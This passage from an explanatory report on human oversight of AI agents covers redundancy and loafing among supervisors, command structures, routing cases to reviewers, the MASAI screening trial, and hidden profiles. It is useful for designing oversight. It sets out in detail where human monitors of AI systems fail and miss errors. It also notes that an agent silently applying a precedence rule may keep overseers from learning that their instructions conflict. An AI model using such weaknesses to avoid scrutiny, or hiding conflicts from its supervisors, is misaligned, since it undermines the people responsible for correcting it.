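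The required double checks had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, far too few to show whether independent checking works. Where the policy left the choice to nurses, they double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Perhaps people check more carefully when they have decided that a check is worthwhile. Or, since the checks weren't assigned at random, the nurses who chose to double-check may have been more careful in general. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses checked.

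Other hospital research points in the same direction, with some exceptions. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double check could have caught 29 earlier errors, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. But *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking. The same paper also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one, partly because most studies never established whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent, and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles.

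This is a concern for Article 14(5), which requires two people to verify a match "separately" but does not specify whether the second may know what the first decided. An operator who tells a colleague "I think it's him, can you confirm?" might satisfy a careless reading of the rule but lose most of its value.

### Groups that work with AI

None of these experiments or hospital wards used AI, only simple automation or none. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies to compare groups with individuals using an actual predictive algorithm. The algorithm was COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Online workers saw a defendant's profile and the program's prediction, then gave their own. After some practice cases, 93 people working alone each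 judged six defendants, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each defendant in a chat room until they agreed.

Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. But the two treated the program quite differently:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Overruled COMPAS when it was wrong | 47% | 32% |
| Overruled COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |

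If we think of the participants as supervisors of COMPAS, groups caught fewer of its errors than individuals did, but also made fewer needless corrections. Discussion made people more willing to accept the program's predictions, but apparently no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. Judging by the chat logs, this was partly because some groups that couldn't agree went with the program's prediction. When supervisors disagree, the AI system's own output can therefore decide the outcome.

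The experiment has limits. The workers had no legal expertise, and COMPAS was right in only about 57% of the cases, so relying on it made little difference to the final score. With a more accurate program, groups would have been more accurate overall than individuals because they deferred to it more, but they would still have caught fewer of its errors. Group members also discussed the cases together, which is nearly the opposite of the separate verification in Article 14(5). Groups did have one advantage. They were only 1.8 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, compared with 14 points for individuals. Groups whose members had different habits of judging relied less on COMPAS, but they weren't more accurate.

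More recent studies of teams do not settle whether they do better than individuals. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered quiz questions with advice from two AI systems. The advice misled them in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first, but in more than 10% when both systems agreed on the same wrong answer. Teams evidently treated agreement as evidence that an answer was right, which is reasonable if the systems make different mistakes but dangerous if they make the same ones. *How team organization influences the ability to solve automation failures*, by Krzywdzinski, Wotschack and colleagues, compared hierarchical with self-managed teams running machines with AI-based assistance, so it addresses how to organise a team rather than whether to use one.

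The older results may not fully carry over to AI. People loaf because someone else might do the work, whatever the type of machine, but they may treat an AI system's output differently from a gauge reading. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers, each working alone, were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed that an AI system had given it. If both members of a pair are reluctant to challenge an AI system, the second one will add less than the experiments with gauges suggest. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most studies of AI oversight are either conceptual or use artificial tasks. An experiment that randomly assigns one or two people to supervise an AI agent in ordinary work would be much more informative, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

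### The volunteer's dilemma

Sensible people can end up loafing even when they aren't lazy. The *volunteer's dilemma*, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, is a simple model of how this happens.

Suppose *n* supervisors of the purchasing agent receive the same order. Checking it takes time and effort worth *c* to a supervisor, and a check always finds the error if there is one. If nobody checks, each supervisor loses *L* on average. A lone supervisor will check whenever *c* is less than *L*. But when there are several supervisors, a check is wasted if someone else also checks.

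Say that each supervisor skips the check with probability *q*. Someone who skips loses *L* only if the other *n* − 1 people also skip, which happens with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, so skipping and checking must cost the same on average:

*c* = *L* · *q*ⁿ⁻¹, and therefore *q* = (*c*/*L*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The probability that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). This is what it comes to when a check costs a tenth or a fifth of the loss:

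| Supervisors | Each skips (*c*/*L* = 0.1) | Nobody checks (*c*/*L* = 0.1) | Nobody checks (*c*/*L* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.056 | 0.134 |

Each extra supervisor makes it more likely that nobody looks at the order.

The last column also shows that more mistakes can get through when the AI gets better. *L* is an average over all orders, so if the purchasing agent makes half as many mistakes, *L* halves and *c*/*L* doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. With two supervisors, the share of orders that nobody checks then quadruples, so although half as many orders contain a mistake, twice as many mistakes get through. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* reports that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who studied a related problem, found that it can become harder and more expensive to motivate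 human overseers as AI systems become more reliable.

The model has a serious flaw, though: it assumes that a check never fails.

Because real checks miss some errors, a supervisor has a reason to check even when a colleague does too. Suppose a check catches an error with probability *d*. If one supervisor is certain to check, the error still gets past with probability 1 − *d*, and a second check would then catch it with probability *d*. The second check is therefore worthwhile whenever *d*(1 − *d*) is greater than *c*/*L*. With *d* = 0.7 and *c*/*L* = 0.1, *d*(1 − *d*) is 0.21, so both supervisors check every order and together catch 91% of errors. With *d* = 0.95 and the same *c*/*L*, each supervisor occasionally skips a check, but the pair still misses only about 1% of errors, compared with 5% for one person. At this value of *c*/*L*, two supervisors do worse than one only if a single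 check catches more than about 99% of errors.

This fits the experiments better than the simple version. It explains why people make less effort when their partner is highly reliable but not when the partner visibly makes mistakes, and why pairs usually do at least as well as individuals. The model also has a second kind of equilibrium, in which one person always checks and everyone else relies on them. The purchasing company can produce this by assigning each check to one named person, but the three supervisors then perform no better than one.

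### Sagan's warning and the replies to it

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that posting more guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Guards may pay less attention because they rely on each other. Each new guard might also secretly work for thieves. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, as the purchasing company would if it raised the agent's spending limit because three people now watch the agent.

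Cymek and colleagues report Sagan's example of the first effect. If each new person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%, two or three people are better than one, but larger crews eventually become worse. We can reproduce this pattern by assuming that a lone guard catches 90% of intruders and that each added guard lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two guards then catch 93.8%, three catch 93.6%, four catch 90.8% and five catch 83.2%.

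Sagan's 15% is an assumption, and the monitoring experiments described above stopped at two people, so they can't show whether or where the curve turns down. Skitka cites an older experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. The task was very simple, though, and Skitka gives only this ratio, so the result can't be compared with Sagan's 15%.

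Of the ways companies can respond, individual scoring has the best support, because it removed the loafing in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. Several laboratory experiments have tested blinding, with good results for effort and less certain ones for errors caught. Blinding takes longer, because the second person has to start from scratch, and it may produce more false alarms. It also hides only the colleague's verdict, so two people who separately verify a face match still both see the match the AI proposed.

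Giving supervisors different tasks should help in theory. Cymek notes that people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other, and if only one supervisor is responsible for phoning the supplier, that person is in the same position as the lone supervisor in the volunteer's dilemma. But then nobody else catches what that supervisor misses. None of the experiments above compared different tasks with duplicate ones, so this remains a plausible idea for supervising AI.

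Airports already use planted test errors: their X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into the luggage scans. People are bad at finding things they almost never see, and the fake images make weapons appear more often. For the purchasing agent, the security officer could insert a few forged orders, with a safeguard that blocks payment. In the volunteer's dilemma, this works if supervisors are personally penalized for missing a test. When a share *t* of orders are tests and each missed test carries a penalty *F*, everyone checks, however many colleagues they have, as long as *t* · *F* is at least *c*, the effort of a check. If that effort is worth €5 and 2% of orders are tests, the penalty must be worth at least €250 to the supervisor. The studies above did not try this with pairs of supervisors, let alone with pairs supervising an AI.

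Even without penalties, the company could use planted errors to measure how often two supervisors miss the same thing, which it can hardly learn otherwise. If the project lead and the budget holder each miss 20% of the planted errors, and their mistakes are independent, they would both miss the same 4%. If the tests show that they both miss the same 15%, the second check catches only a quarter of the errors that the first misses.

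## Dividing supervision by rank, subject and case

If two supervisors miss the same errors, the second catches nothing extra, so a company may get more from its supervisors by giving them different work. It can rank them so that one person has the final say, give each of them a subject, such as money or security, or decide case by case who should check the AI's work. Organisations have long divided the supervision of human staff by rank and subject, and much of that experience seems to carry over to AI agents. However, an agent may not complain about contradictory instructions, as a human employee usually would.

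### One boss, two bosses or a joint command

Henri Fayol, a French engineer who ran a large mining and metals company, made *unity of command* one of his principles of management in *Administration industrielle et générale* (1916). Under this principle, an employee should receive orders for any action from only one superior. Fayol thought dual command caused conflict wherever it appeared, including in armies and families.

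Under this principle, only one person may instruct the purchasing agent, most naturally the project lead. A budget holder who wants a cheaper sensor has to ask the project lead. If they disagree, the dispute goes up through engineering and finance until it reaches someone in charge of both, perhaps the managing director. Fayol knew this could be slow, so he let people in different departments settle a matter directly as long as their superiors agreed and were told the result.

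The agent then never receives contradictory instructions, but specialists lose their authority over it. Herbert Simon made this objection in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), using the example of an accountant who works under an educator in a school department. If only the educator may give the accountant orders, the finance department can't tell the accountant how to keep the books. Similarly, the security officer may know that a supplier's new bank account is false, but she must persuade a project lead who has a deadline. Simon argued this without measuring it, but it is hard to see how a large organisation could follow Fayol's principle strictly.

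A *matrix organisation* deliberately gives up unity of command. Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence's *Matrix* (1977), the classic account, applies the term to any organisation with more than one line of command. An engineer might report to both the head of engineering and a project manager. In the purchasing company, the project lead could instruct the agent on what to buy and when, and the budget holder could instruct it on prices and payments. The two bosses have to settle their own disputes, but a common superior steps in if they fail and keeps either from becoming too powerful.

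*Problems of Matrix Organizations* (Davis and Lawrence, 1978) describes the typical failures. Bosses fight for power, or staff no longer know whom to obey. Some companies come to believe that every decision needs a meeting, which the paper calls "groupitis". In others, so many people must clear each decision that nothing happens. Davis and Lawrence drew the list from their experience with companies, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. They advised against a matrix unless a company really needs one, for example because it must give equal attention to technical quality and cost.

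In a matrix organization, an employee with two bosses does much to keep the arrangement working by noticing when they want incompatible things and telling them. An AI agent with a precedence rule for conflicting instructions may simply apply the rule, so the bosses might never learn that they disagreed. A company that puts an agent in this position therefore needs some way of reporting conflicts, because it can no longer rely on an employee to raise them.

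*Unified command* comes from the Incident Command System, a way of organising emergency work that Californian fire agencies developed after the wildfires of 1970. During those fires, lines of authority were unclear, communications were incompatible, and supervisors had too many people reporting to them. When a fire crosses a county border, several agencies have legal authority over it. Under unified command, their commanders agree on one set of objectives and approve one plan. A single operations chief carries out the plan, so each firefighter still has only one boss.

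The purchasing company could copy this. Each Monday, the three supervisors might agree that the sensors must arrive within ten days and cost at most €20,000 in total, and that money may go only to accounts someone has confirmed by phone. The project lead then instructs the agent within those limits. In Yanco and Drury's terms, this turns several uncoordinated humans into a team. Disputes come up before the agent receives any instruction. Under the US Coast Guard's guidance, commanders who can't agree normally defer to the agency with primary jurisdiction over the issue. By the same rule, the budget holder would decide disputes about money and the security officer those about bank accounts.

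Unified command fails if the commanders don't work together. In July 2001, New York's mayor issued a directive on who should command which emergencies. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the response at the World Trade Center two months later lacked the unified command envisaged in the directive, and that the police and fire departments largely ran separate operations. Agreeing on objectives also takes time, so it is worthwhile only if one agreement covers many orders.

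For routine purchasing, unified command still looks like the best of the three designs, because every supervisor's concerns reach the agent without conflicting orders. It can also let a security officer act alone to suspend the agent, much as the safety officer in the Incident Command System can halt unsafe acts without waiting for the commanders.

### Three layers of oversight

These designs settle who commands the agent from day to day, but some problems are visible only across many purchases. Suppose the agent pays one supplier 3% too much. On a €400 order that is €12, and no project lead would stop the order for it. Over 5,000 such orders a year, it adds up to €60,000.

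This is the main reason for the three layers that Gaube and colleagues propose. *Real-time oversight* halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* reviews many cases together and leads to retraining or redesigning the system, or changing the work around it. *Compliance oversight* enforces laws and contracts. The boundaries between the layers are not very sharp. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but in their example a hospital's compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining, which seems slower. The layers are roles, so one person can work in two of them.

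At the purchasing company, all three supervisors work mainly in the real-time layer. Nobody is assigned to compare three months of prices or check whether the agent follows the company's rules on competitive bids.

Supervisors at different layers depend on each other for information, because those who find a risk they can't deal with have to pass it to someone who can. In the hiring example, the hiring manager reports problems with individual applicants to the technician and the compliance officers. The technician tells the others about problems that affect whole groups, and the compliance officers report back when they find a serious fairness issue. One finding may require action by several supervisors. In the radiology example, a radiologist overrides a wrong output, a committee restricts the program to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions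 and informs the vendor.

Supervisors at the systemic layer need more than complaints. For air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues suggest logging the intermediate steps of a predicted flight path, such as the wind estimates, so that experts can find out why a prediction was wrong. Systemic supervisors also need to know how many cases went well. Ten flagged orders are alarming if the project lead reviewed 50, but much less so if the project lead reviewed 5,000. Those who supervise individual cases therefore have to report how many they reviewed, as well as any corrections they made without telling anyone. Information should also flow back to them quickly. If the technician discovers that the transcription fails on a particular accent, the hiring manager needs to know before the next interview. Some information will still get lost, as it does whenever supervision is divided into layers.

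### Institutions built on distrust

The layers work only if the people in them do their jobs. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that these people may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its rules build in distrust, for example through elections and independent courts.

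Laux distinguishes *first-degree* overseers, who can influence a decision before it is final, from *second-degree* overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, human content moderators are first-degree overseers, and the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against their decisions, is a second-degree one. For the purchasing agent, the project lead is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who reads old orders would be a second-degree one.

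He condenses Sztompka's list of democratic rules into six principles:

- *Justification*: an organisation that uses AI should give reasons for doing so, and evidence that its human oversight works.
- *Periodical mandates*: auditors should rotate, so that they don't go easy on a client in the hope of another contract.
- *Collective decisions*: several people should decide together, because one of them may have bad motives.
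- *Limited competence of institutions*: no single oversight body should accumulate too much power. ("Competence" here means legal authority.)
- *Justiciability and accountability*: people whom a decision harms should be able to appeal or complain, and overseers might be liable for negligence.
- *Transparency*: the public should know whether a human is really involved, how the oversight works and how well it performs.

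The principles can conflict. An auditor who has to leave after two years may have only just learned how the agent fails. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of skill. He also favors having several second-degree bodies of similar technical ability, perhaps competing in a market. This conflicts somewhat with his case for rotation, since auditors who compete for clients have a reason to please them.

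The two-person rule in Article 14(5) may be enough to hinder a corrupt person. But Laux argues that if the aim is better judgment, the law should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain anything from pooling their views. In the error table for approval rules, only two-of-three approval did better than a lone supervisor on both bad orders and good ones, which supports his argument. He also warns that groups can amplify their members' mistakes.

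Laux expects all six principles to improve incentives where they apply, but he is less sure that rotation, collective decisions or limits on power make overseers more competent. He argues from democratic theory and did not test his claims. He wrote mainly about public institutions, while the AI Act was still a proposal. The cheapest way for a private company to apply the principles is probably to have someone outside the finance team audit the budget holder's approvals, and to replace that auditor every few years.

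### Choosing a supervisor case by case

Dividing supervision by subject sends the security officer every change of bank account, including the many that are obviously fine. *Routing* instead chooses a supervisor for each case. Machine learning researchers study this choice as *learning to defer*, in which a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to hand it to an expert. The expert may be a person or a more capable AI model.

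Suppose a wrong decision on order *x* costs *L*. If option *j* decides, the chance of error is *e*ⱼ(*x*), and the attention costs *c*ⱼ. The router should pick the option with the lowest value of

*L* · *e*ⱼ(*x*) + *c*ⱼ.

For one order, the figures in euros might be:

| Who decides | Chance of error | Cost of attention | Total if *L* = 100 | Total if *L* = 70 | Total if *L* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
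| AI alone | 0.08 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Project lead | 0.05 | 2 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Security officer | 0.01 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

The order should go to the security officer if a mistake costs €100, but the agent should decide alone if a mistake costs €50, even though it makes eight times as many errors as she does. The project lead is the best choice only if a mistake costs between about €67 and €75, and even then the saving is at most 14 cents per order, so the company would lose little by leaving the project lead out of the routing for orders like this one.

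Many companies already use a crude version of this rule when they require a signature for orders above a certain amount. If the chances of error and the attention needed for review are the same for every order, and a mistake costs the full price of the order, the formula gives exactly such thresholds. A learned router improves on them only to the extent that it correctly predicts which orders are hard, and for whom.

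Routing assigns an order to a supervisor before anyone has looked at it, while escalation passes it to another supervisor after a first look. Suppose the project lead sees every order and is unsure about a fifth of them. The project lead gets 21% of those wrong and 1% of the rest, which still averages 5%. The doubtful orders go to the security officer, who gets 1% of them wrong. With *L* = 100, each order costs on average €2 for the project lead's time, €1 for the officer's and €1 for the remaining errors. The total is €4, compared with €6 for sending every order straight to the officer.

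But this depends on the project lead knowing when to doubt. If the project lead escalates a random fifth of the orders, the total rises to €7.20, which is worse than having the project lead decide everything. Escalation also fails when people don't know whose case it is. Gaube and colleagues list unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors among the risks in air traffic control. A company can reduce both problems by writing down which orders the project lead must always escalate.

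### How a system learns whom to ask

The formula requires an estimate of *e*ⱼ(*x*), which usually comes from training on past cases where the right answer and each expert's answer are known. Minimising the number of wrong decisions directly is computationally hard, so researchers minimise a *surrogate loss*, a quantity that is easier to minimise and ideally leads to the same choices. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2022) was the first to extend such a loss from one expert to several while training the classifier and the router together.

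Verma and colleagues compared two ways of producing the estimates for the experts. One derives them all from a single set of competing scores, while the other makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. In theory, misjudging one expert affects the estimates for the others only in the first version, but the team found trade-offs in practice. They tested both versions on classifying galaxies, skin lesions and hate speech. Their system could also consult a subset of the experts instead of just one.

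*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger pool of experts can seriously degrade a system's predictions, even though its router can ignore the bad ones. The system has to learn whom to trust as well as how to do its own task, and it ends up learning its own task badly. With a single expert, this happens only under specific conditions. The paper's remedy is to use the evidence to identify one reliable expert for each case, and then train almost as if there were no others.

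Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, criticize the common practice of treating "answer A", "answer B", "ask expert 1" and "ask expert 2" as competing options in one training problem. They argue that a series of earlier fixes still suffers from faults such as "winner-take-all starvation". They instead train a classifier and a fully separate estimate for each expert. Separate estimates are also easier for a company to compare with each supervisor's actual record.

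*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a way to assign cases to experts without training a router. The AI first uses conformal prediction to produce a set of answers that it can't rule out. This technique makes such sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. If the set has more than one answer, the method looks up each expert's record on past cases in which both the right answer and the expert's own answer were in that set. The expert with the highest share of correct answers on those cases gets the new one. The fallback is the expert with the best overall record.

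Suppose the purchasing agent can't tell whether a new bank account is fraudulent. The project lead has decided 40 such cases and got 30 right (75%), while the security officer has decided 20 and got 19 right (95%). The case goes to the security officer, even if the project lead is better at everything else. This method is easy to explain to the people involved, but it is unreliable when records are short. A newcomer who had decided one such case correctly would score 100% and get the case instead.

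All of this requires data on supervisors' answers, which are expensive to collect. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes algorithms that reduce this cost by asking only some of the experts about each training example. At the rates in the table, getting both supervisors' opinions on 1,000 old orders would cost €7,000 of their time. Training also requires the right answer for each order, but if a supervisor refuses an order, the company may never find out whether it was fraudulent.

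### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on routing in practice comes from breast cancer screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could select which mammograms need a second reader.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists viewed after first reading the images without the marks. The radiologists made the final decision on whether to call a woman back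 for more tests. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI.

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. That is about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. Yet screening detected more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False positives did not rise significantly.

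Some detected cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily a benefit. The main outcome was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which appear after a normal result, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for the saved work, and the top of that range is just below the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that the AI-supported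 procedure was not much worse and may have been better.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one centre.

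The trial can't show how much of this was due to the routing, because the AI group also differed from the control group in having the scores and the marks on the images. But the score did direct the second readers' attention very well. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that 7% of the examinations in the AI group had a score of 10, and that these contained 208 of the 244 detected cancers, or 85%. If the clinic had picked the same number of examinations at random, the second readers would have seen about 7% of those cancers. The 85% is somewhat too high, because the 244 leave out cancers that a lone reader missed.

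The MASAI trial involved oversight of AI only in a limited sense. Radiologists looked at every image and could disregard the AI, so they were first-degree overseers in Laux's terms. The control group had no AI to oversee, so the trial compared two ways of reading mammograms, not two ways of supervising AI. Its results do not show how often a radiologist corrected the AI or whether a second radiologist would have corrected it more often. The router also did not assign cases by radiologists' skill, apart from a rule that only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

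In MASAI, the AI's score also determined how many people checked its work, so a cancer that wrongly got a low score lost its second reader. The retrospective study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* suggests that this is a real weakness. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so more than half of those would have had only one reader.

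Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, hoping that high scores would make readers more alert and low scores would make them less likely to raise false alarms. They saw no harmful automation bias in the results, but Sánchez reviews smaller studies in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Lång and colleagues also caution that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI over time. It should become possible to observe whether they do, since many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

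### Where routing goes wrong

MASAI's router only had to choose between one reader and two. A router that chooses between particular people needs to know how accurate each of them is, which is hard to measure when errors are rare. In the example with *L* = 100, the security officer is the best choice as long as her error rate is below 2%. Suppose the company grades 100 of her decisions. If her true error rate is 1%, she will still make two or more mistakes with probability 0.26. If it is 2%, she will make at most one with probability 0.40. So grading 100 decisions, which may take months to collect, barely helps the company decide whether she should get these orders.

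The router's choices make this worse. If it stops sending orders to the project lead after a few mistakes, it gets no further evidence of whether the project lead has improved. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses a version of this problem, in which the system estimates people's accuracy from feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. A simple precaution is to send a few orders to a randomly chosen supervisor. Planted errors also help, because the company already knows the right answers.

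With good estimates, the best expert gets too much work. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) notes that in many real applications a small group of experts is favoured for most cases. If the security officer can handle ten orders an hour on average, the standard queueing formula for one reviewer gives an average wait before review of 6 minutes when she gets five orders an hour, and 54 minutes when she gets nine.

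These figures understate the delay an extra order causes, because it also holds up the orders behind it. One more order adds about 18 minutes of waiting in total when the officer gets five an hour, and almost ten hours when she gets nine. If an hour's delay to one order costs the company €2, the router should start sending orders to the project lead once the officer gets about six an hour, when she is still free 40% of the time. A router that ignores queues would keep sending her orders until she could no longer keep up. By then she would probably also be making more mistakes, so the estimate that led the router to choose her would be out of date.

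Some orders raise questions outside parts, budgets and forged invoices, the subjects the three supervisors cover. Suppose the agent finds a cheap supplier whose owner may be under international sanctions, which none of the supervisors knows much about. Say the chance of error is 40% for the agent alone, 39% for the project lead and 38% for the security officer. With *L* = 100, the totals are €40, €41 and €43, so under the formula the agent decides alone. This happens because the supervisors are hardly more accurate than the agent, even though this kind of order most needs a person's attention.

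The company can fix the formula by adding another option, such as holding the order until someone finds a competent person. If holding it costs €15, this is by far the cheapest choice here, and it changes nothing for the orders in the table. Someone must be responsible for the held orders, or they will pile up. The router must also detect when it can't route an order reliably, and a system trained on ordinary orders may assign high confidence to a strange one. MASAI had a default for the easiest version of this problem, in which the AI produces no score. This happened with 306 examinations in the interim analysis, just under 1% of the AI group, and examinations that the AI could not process went to two radiologists, as they would have without it.

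## How information reaches each supervisor

Sending an order to the right supervisor helps only if that person also sees the warning signs. Suppose the purchasing agent looks up a supplier's web address and finds that it was registered nine days ago. A new address can belong to an honest firm or to a thief impersonating a supplier. Only the budget holder can block the payment, so the budget holder needs to see this fact from the agent's records before the money leaves.

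### Four ways to lose a warning

The agent may record the date but not display it, because its designers chose to show only the supplier's name, price and delivery time. It may display the date to the wrong person, such as a project lead who is looking for a delivery time and doesn't know why the age of a web address matters. Someone who understands the warning may fail to pass it on because a meeting is about to start. Or people may assume that the budget holder already knows, as when the security officer reads the date in the log and thinks the payment screen shows it too. This last mistake is probably the hardest to notice, because nobody has skipped a task.

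If a warning has to get through four steps, and each works 90% of the time, it arrives only 66% of the time. Adding a second, independent route of the same length raises this to 88%. If both routes begin with the same display, the second route raises it only to 83%, because a warning that never appears on that display is lost on both. The company could instead have the agent put the date directly on the payment screen. That would leave only two steps, so the warning would arrive 81% of the time, without taking up anyone else's attention.

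The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved several of these losses. According to the Kemeny Commission, which investigated it for the US president, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators thought it was closed. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel, out of the operators' sight. Thirteen months earlier, after a similar incident at another plant, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had warned that operators might misread such a situation and cut off the emergency cooling. The manufacturer did not pass the warning on to the plant.

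### Three harmless facts

Getting one clear warning to one person is easier than recognizing a problem from several facts that look harmless until someone puts them together. Suppose the project lead knows that a supplier's usual salesperson has not answered the phone all week. The budget holder knows that the supplier now wants payment before delivery, and the security officer knows that it has a new bank account. Each of these is common in honest business.

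Say that one order in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that each of the three facts is ten times as common with fraudulent orders as with honest ones. If the facts are otherwise unrelated, the probability of fraud is:

- about 1% for someone who knows one of them
- about 9% for someone who knows two
- about 50% for someone who knows all three.

If a fraudulent order costs 50 times as much as a needless refusal, it makes sense to refuse any order with more than a 2% chance of fraud. All three supervisors should therefore approve this order based on what each of them knows, so it passes even if approval must be unanimous. No approval rule can fix this, because a vote conveys a supervisor's conclusion but not the fact behind it. A two-minute conversation between any two of them would reveal enough to stop the order.

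Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, when the information each member of a group has favours one choice but the group's combined information favours another. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the idea in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three fictional candidates, one of whom had twice as many good traits as either rival. When every student read the full descriptions, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each student read about all of that candidate's bad traits but only two of the eight good ones. The four students together still had the complete description, but only 24% of these groups chose the best candidate. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to do better if their members initially favoured different rivals, because they would have something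 to argue about, but only 12% of those groups chose the best candidate.

One reason is probability. Suppose each of three supervisors mentions any fact they know in a meeting with probability 0.4. A fact that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78, compared with 0.4 for a fact that only one of them knows. All three facts about the supplier come up in only 6% of meetings.

Mentioning a fact may not be enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) studied individuals and found that most of those who started with misleading information failed to find the right answer. Participants judged the information in a way that favoured their first preference. A project lead who has already decided that the supplier is fine may hear about the new bank account and consider it unimportant.

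Later research confirms the 1985 result. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups in which everyone had all the information. They also mentioned far more of the information that members shared than of the information only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups decided better when they mentioned a larger share of the available facts, and this mattered more than how much of the discussion they spent on facts only one member knew. So each supervisor should probably state every relevant fact once, even if nobody discusses it further. The medium made no difference, so moving the discussion from a meeting to a chat channel is unlikely to help by itself.

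These experiments show how groups cope with a hidden profile, but not how often one occurs, because the researchers deliberately distributed the facts so that they would mislead. Such a distribution may be rare in ordinary purchasing, but a thief who knows how the company divides its checks has a good reason to create one.

Groups can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured choice. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. For three people who have to approve orders together every day, it seems simpler for each to enter the facts they know on a common form before anyone gives an opinion.

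### What two people learn from the same screen

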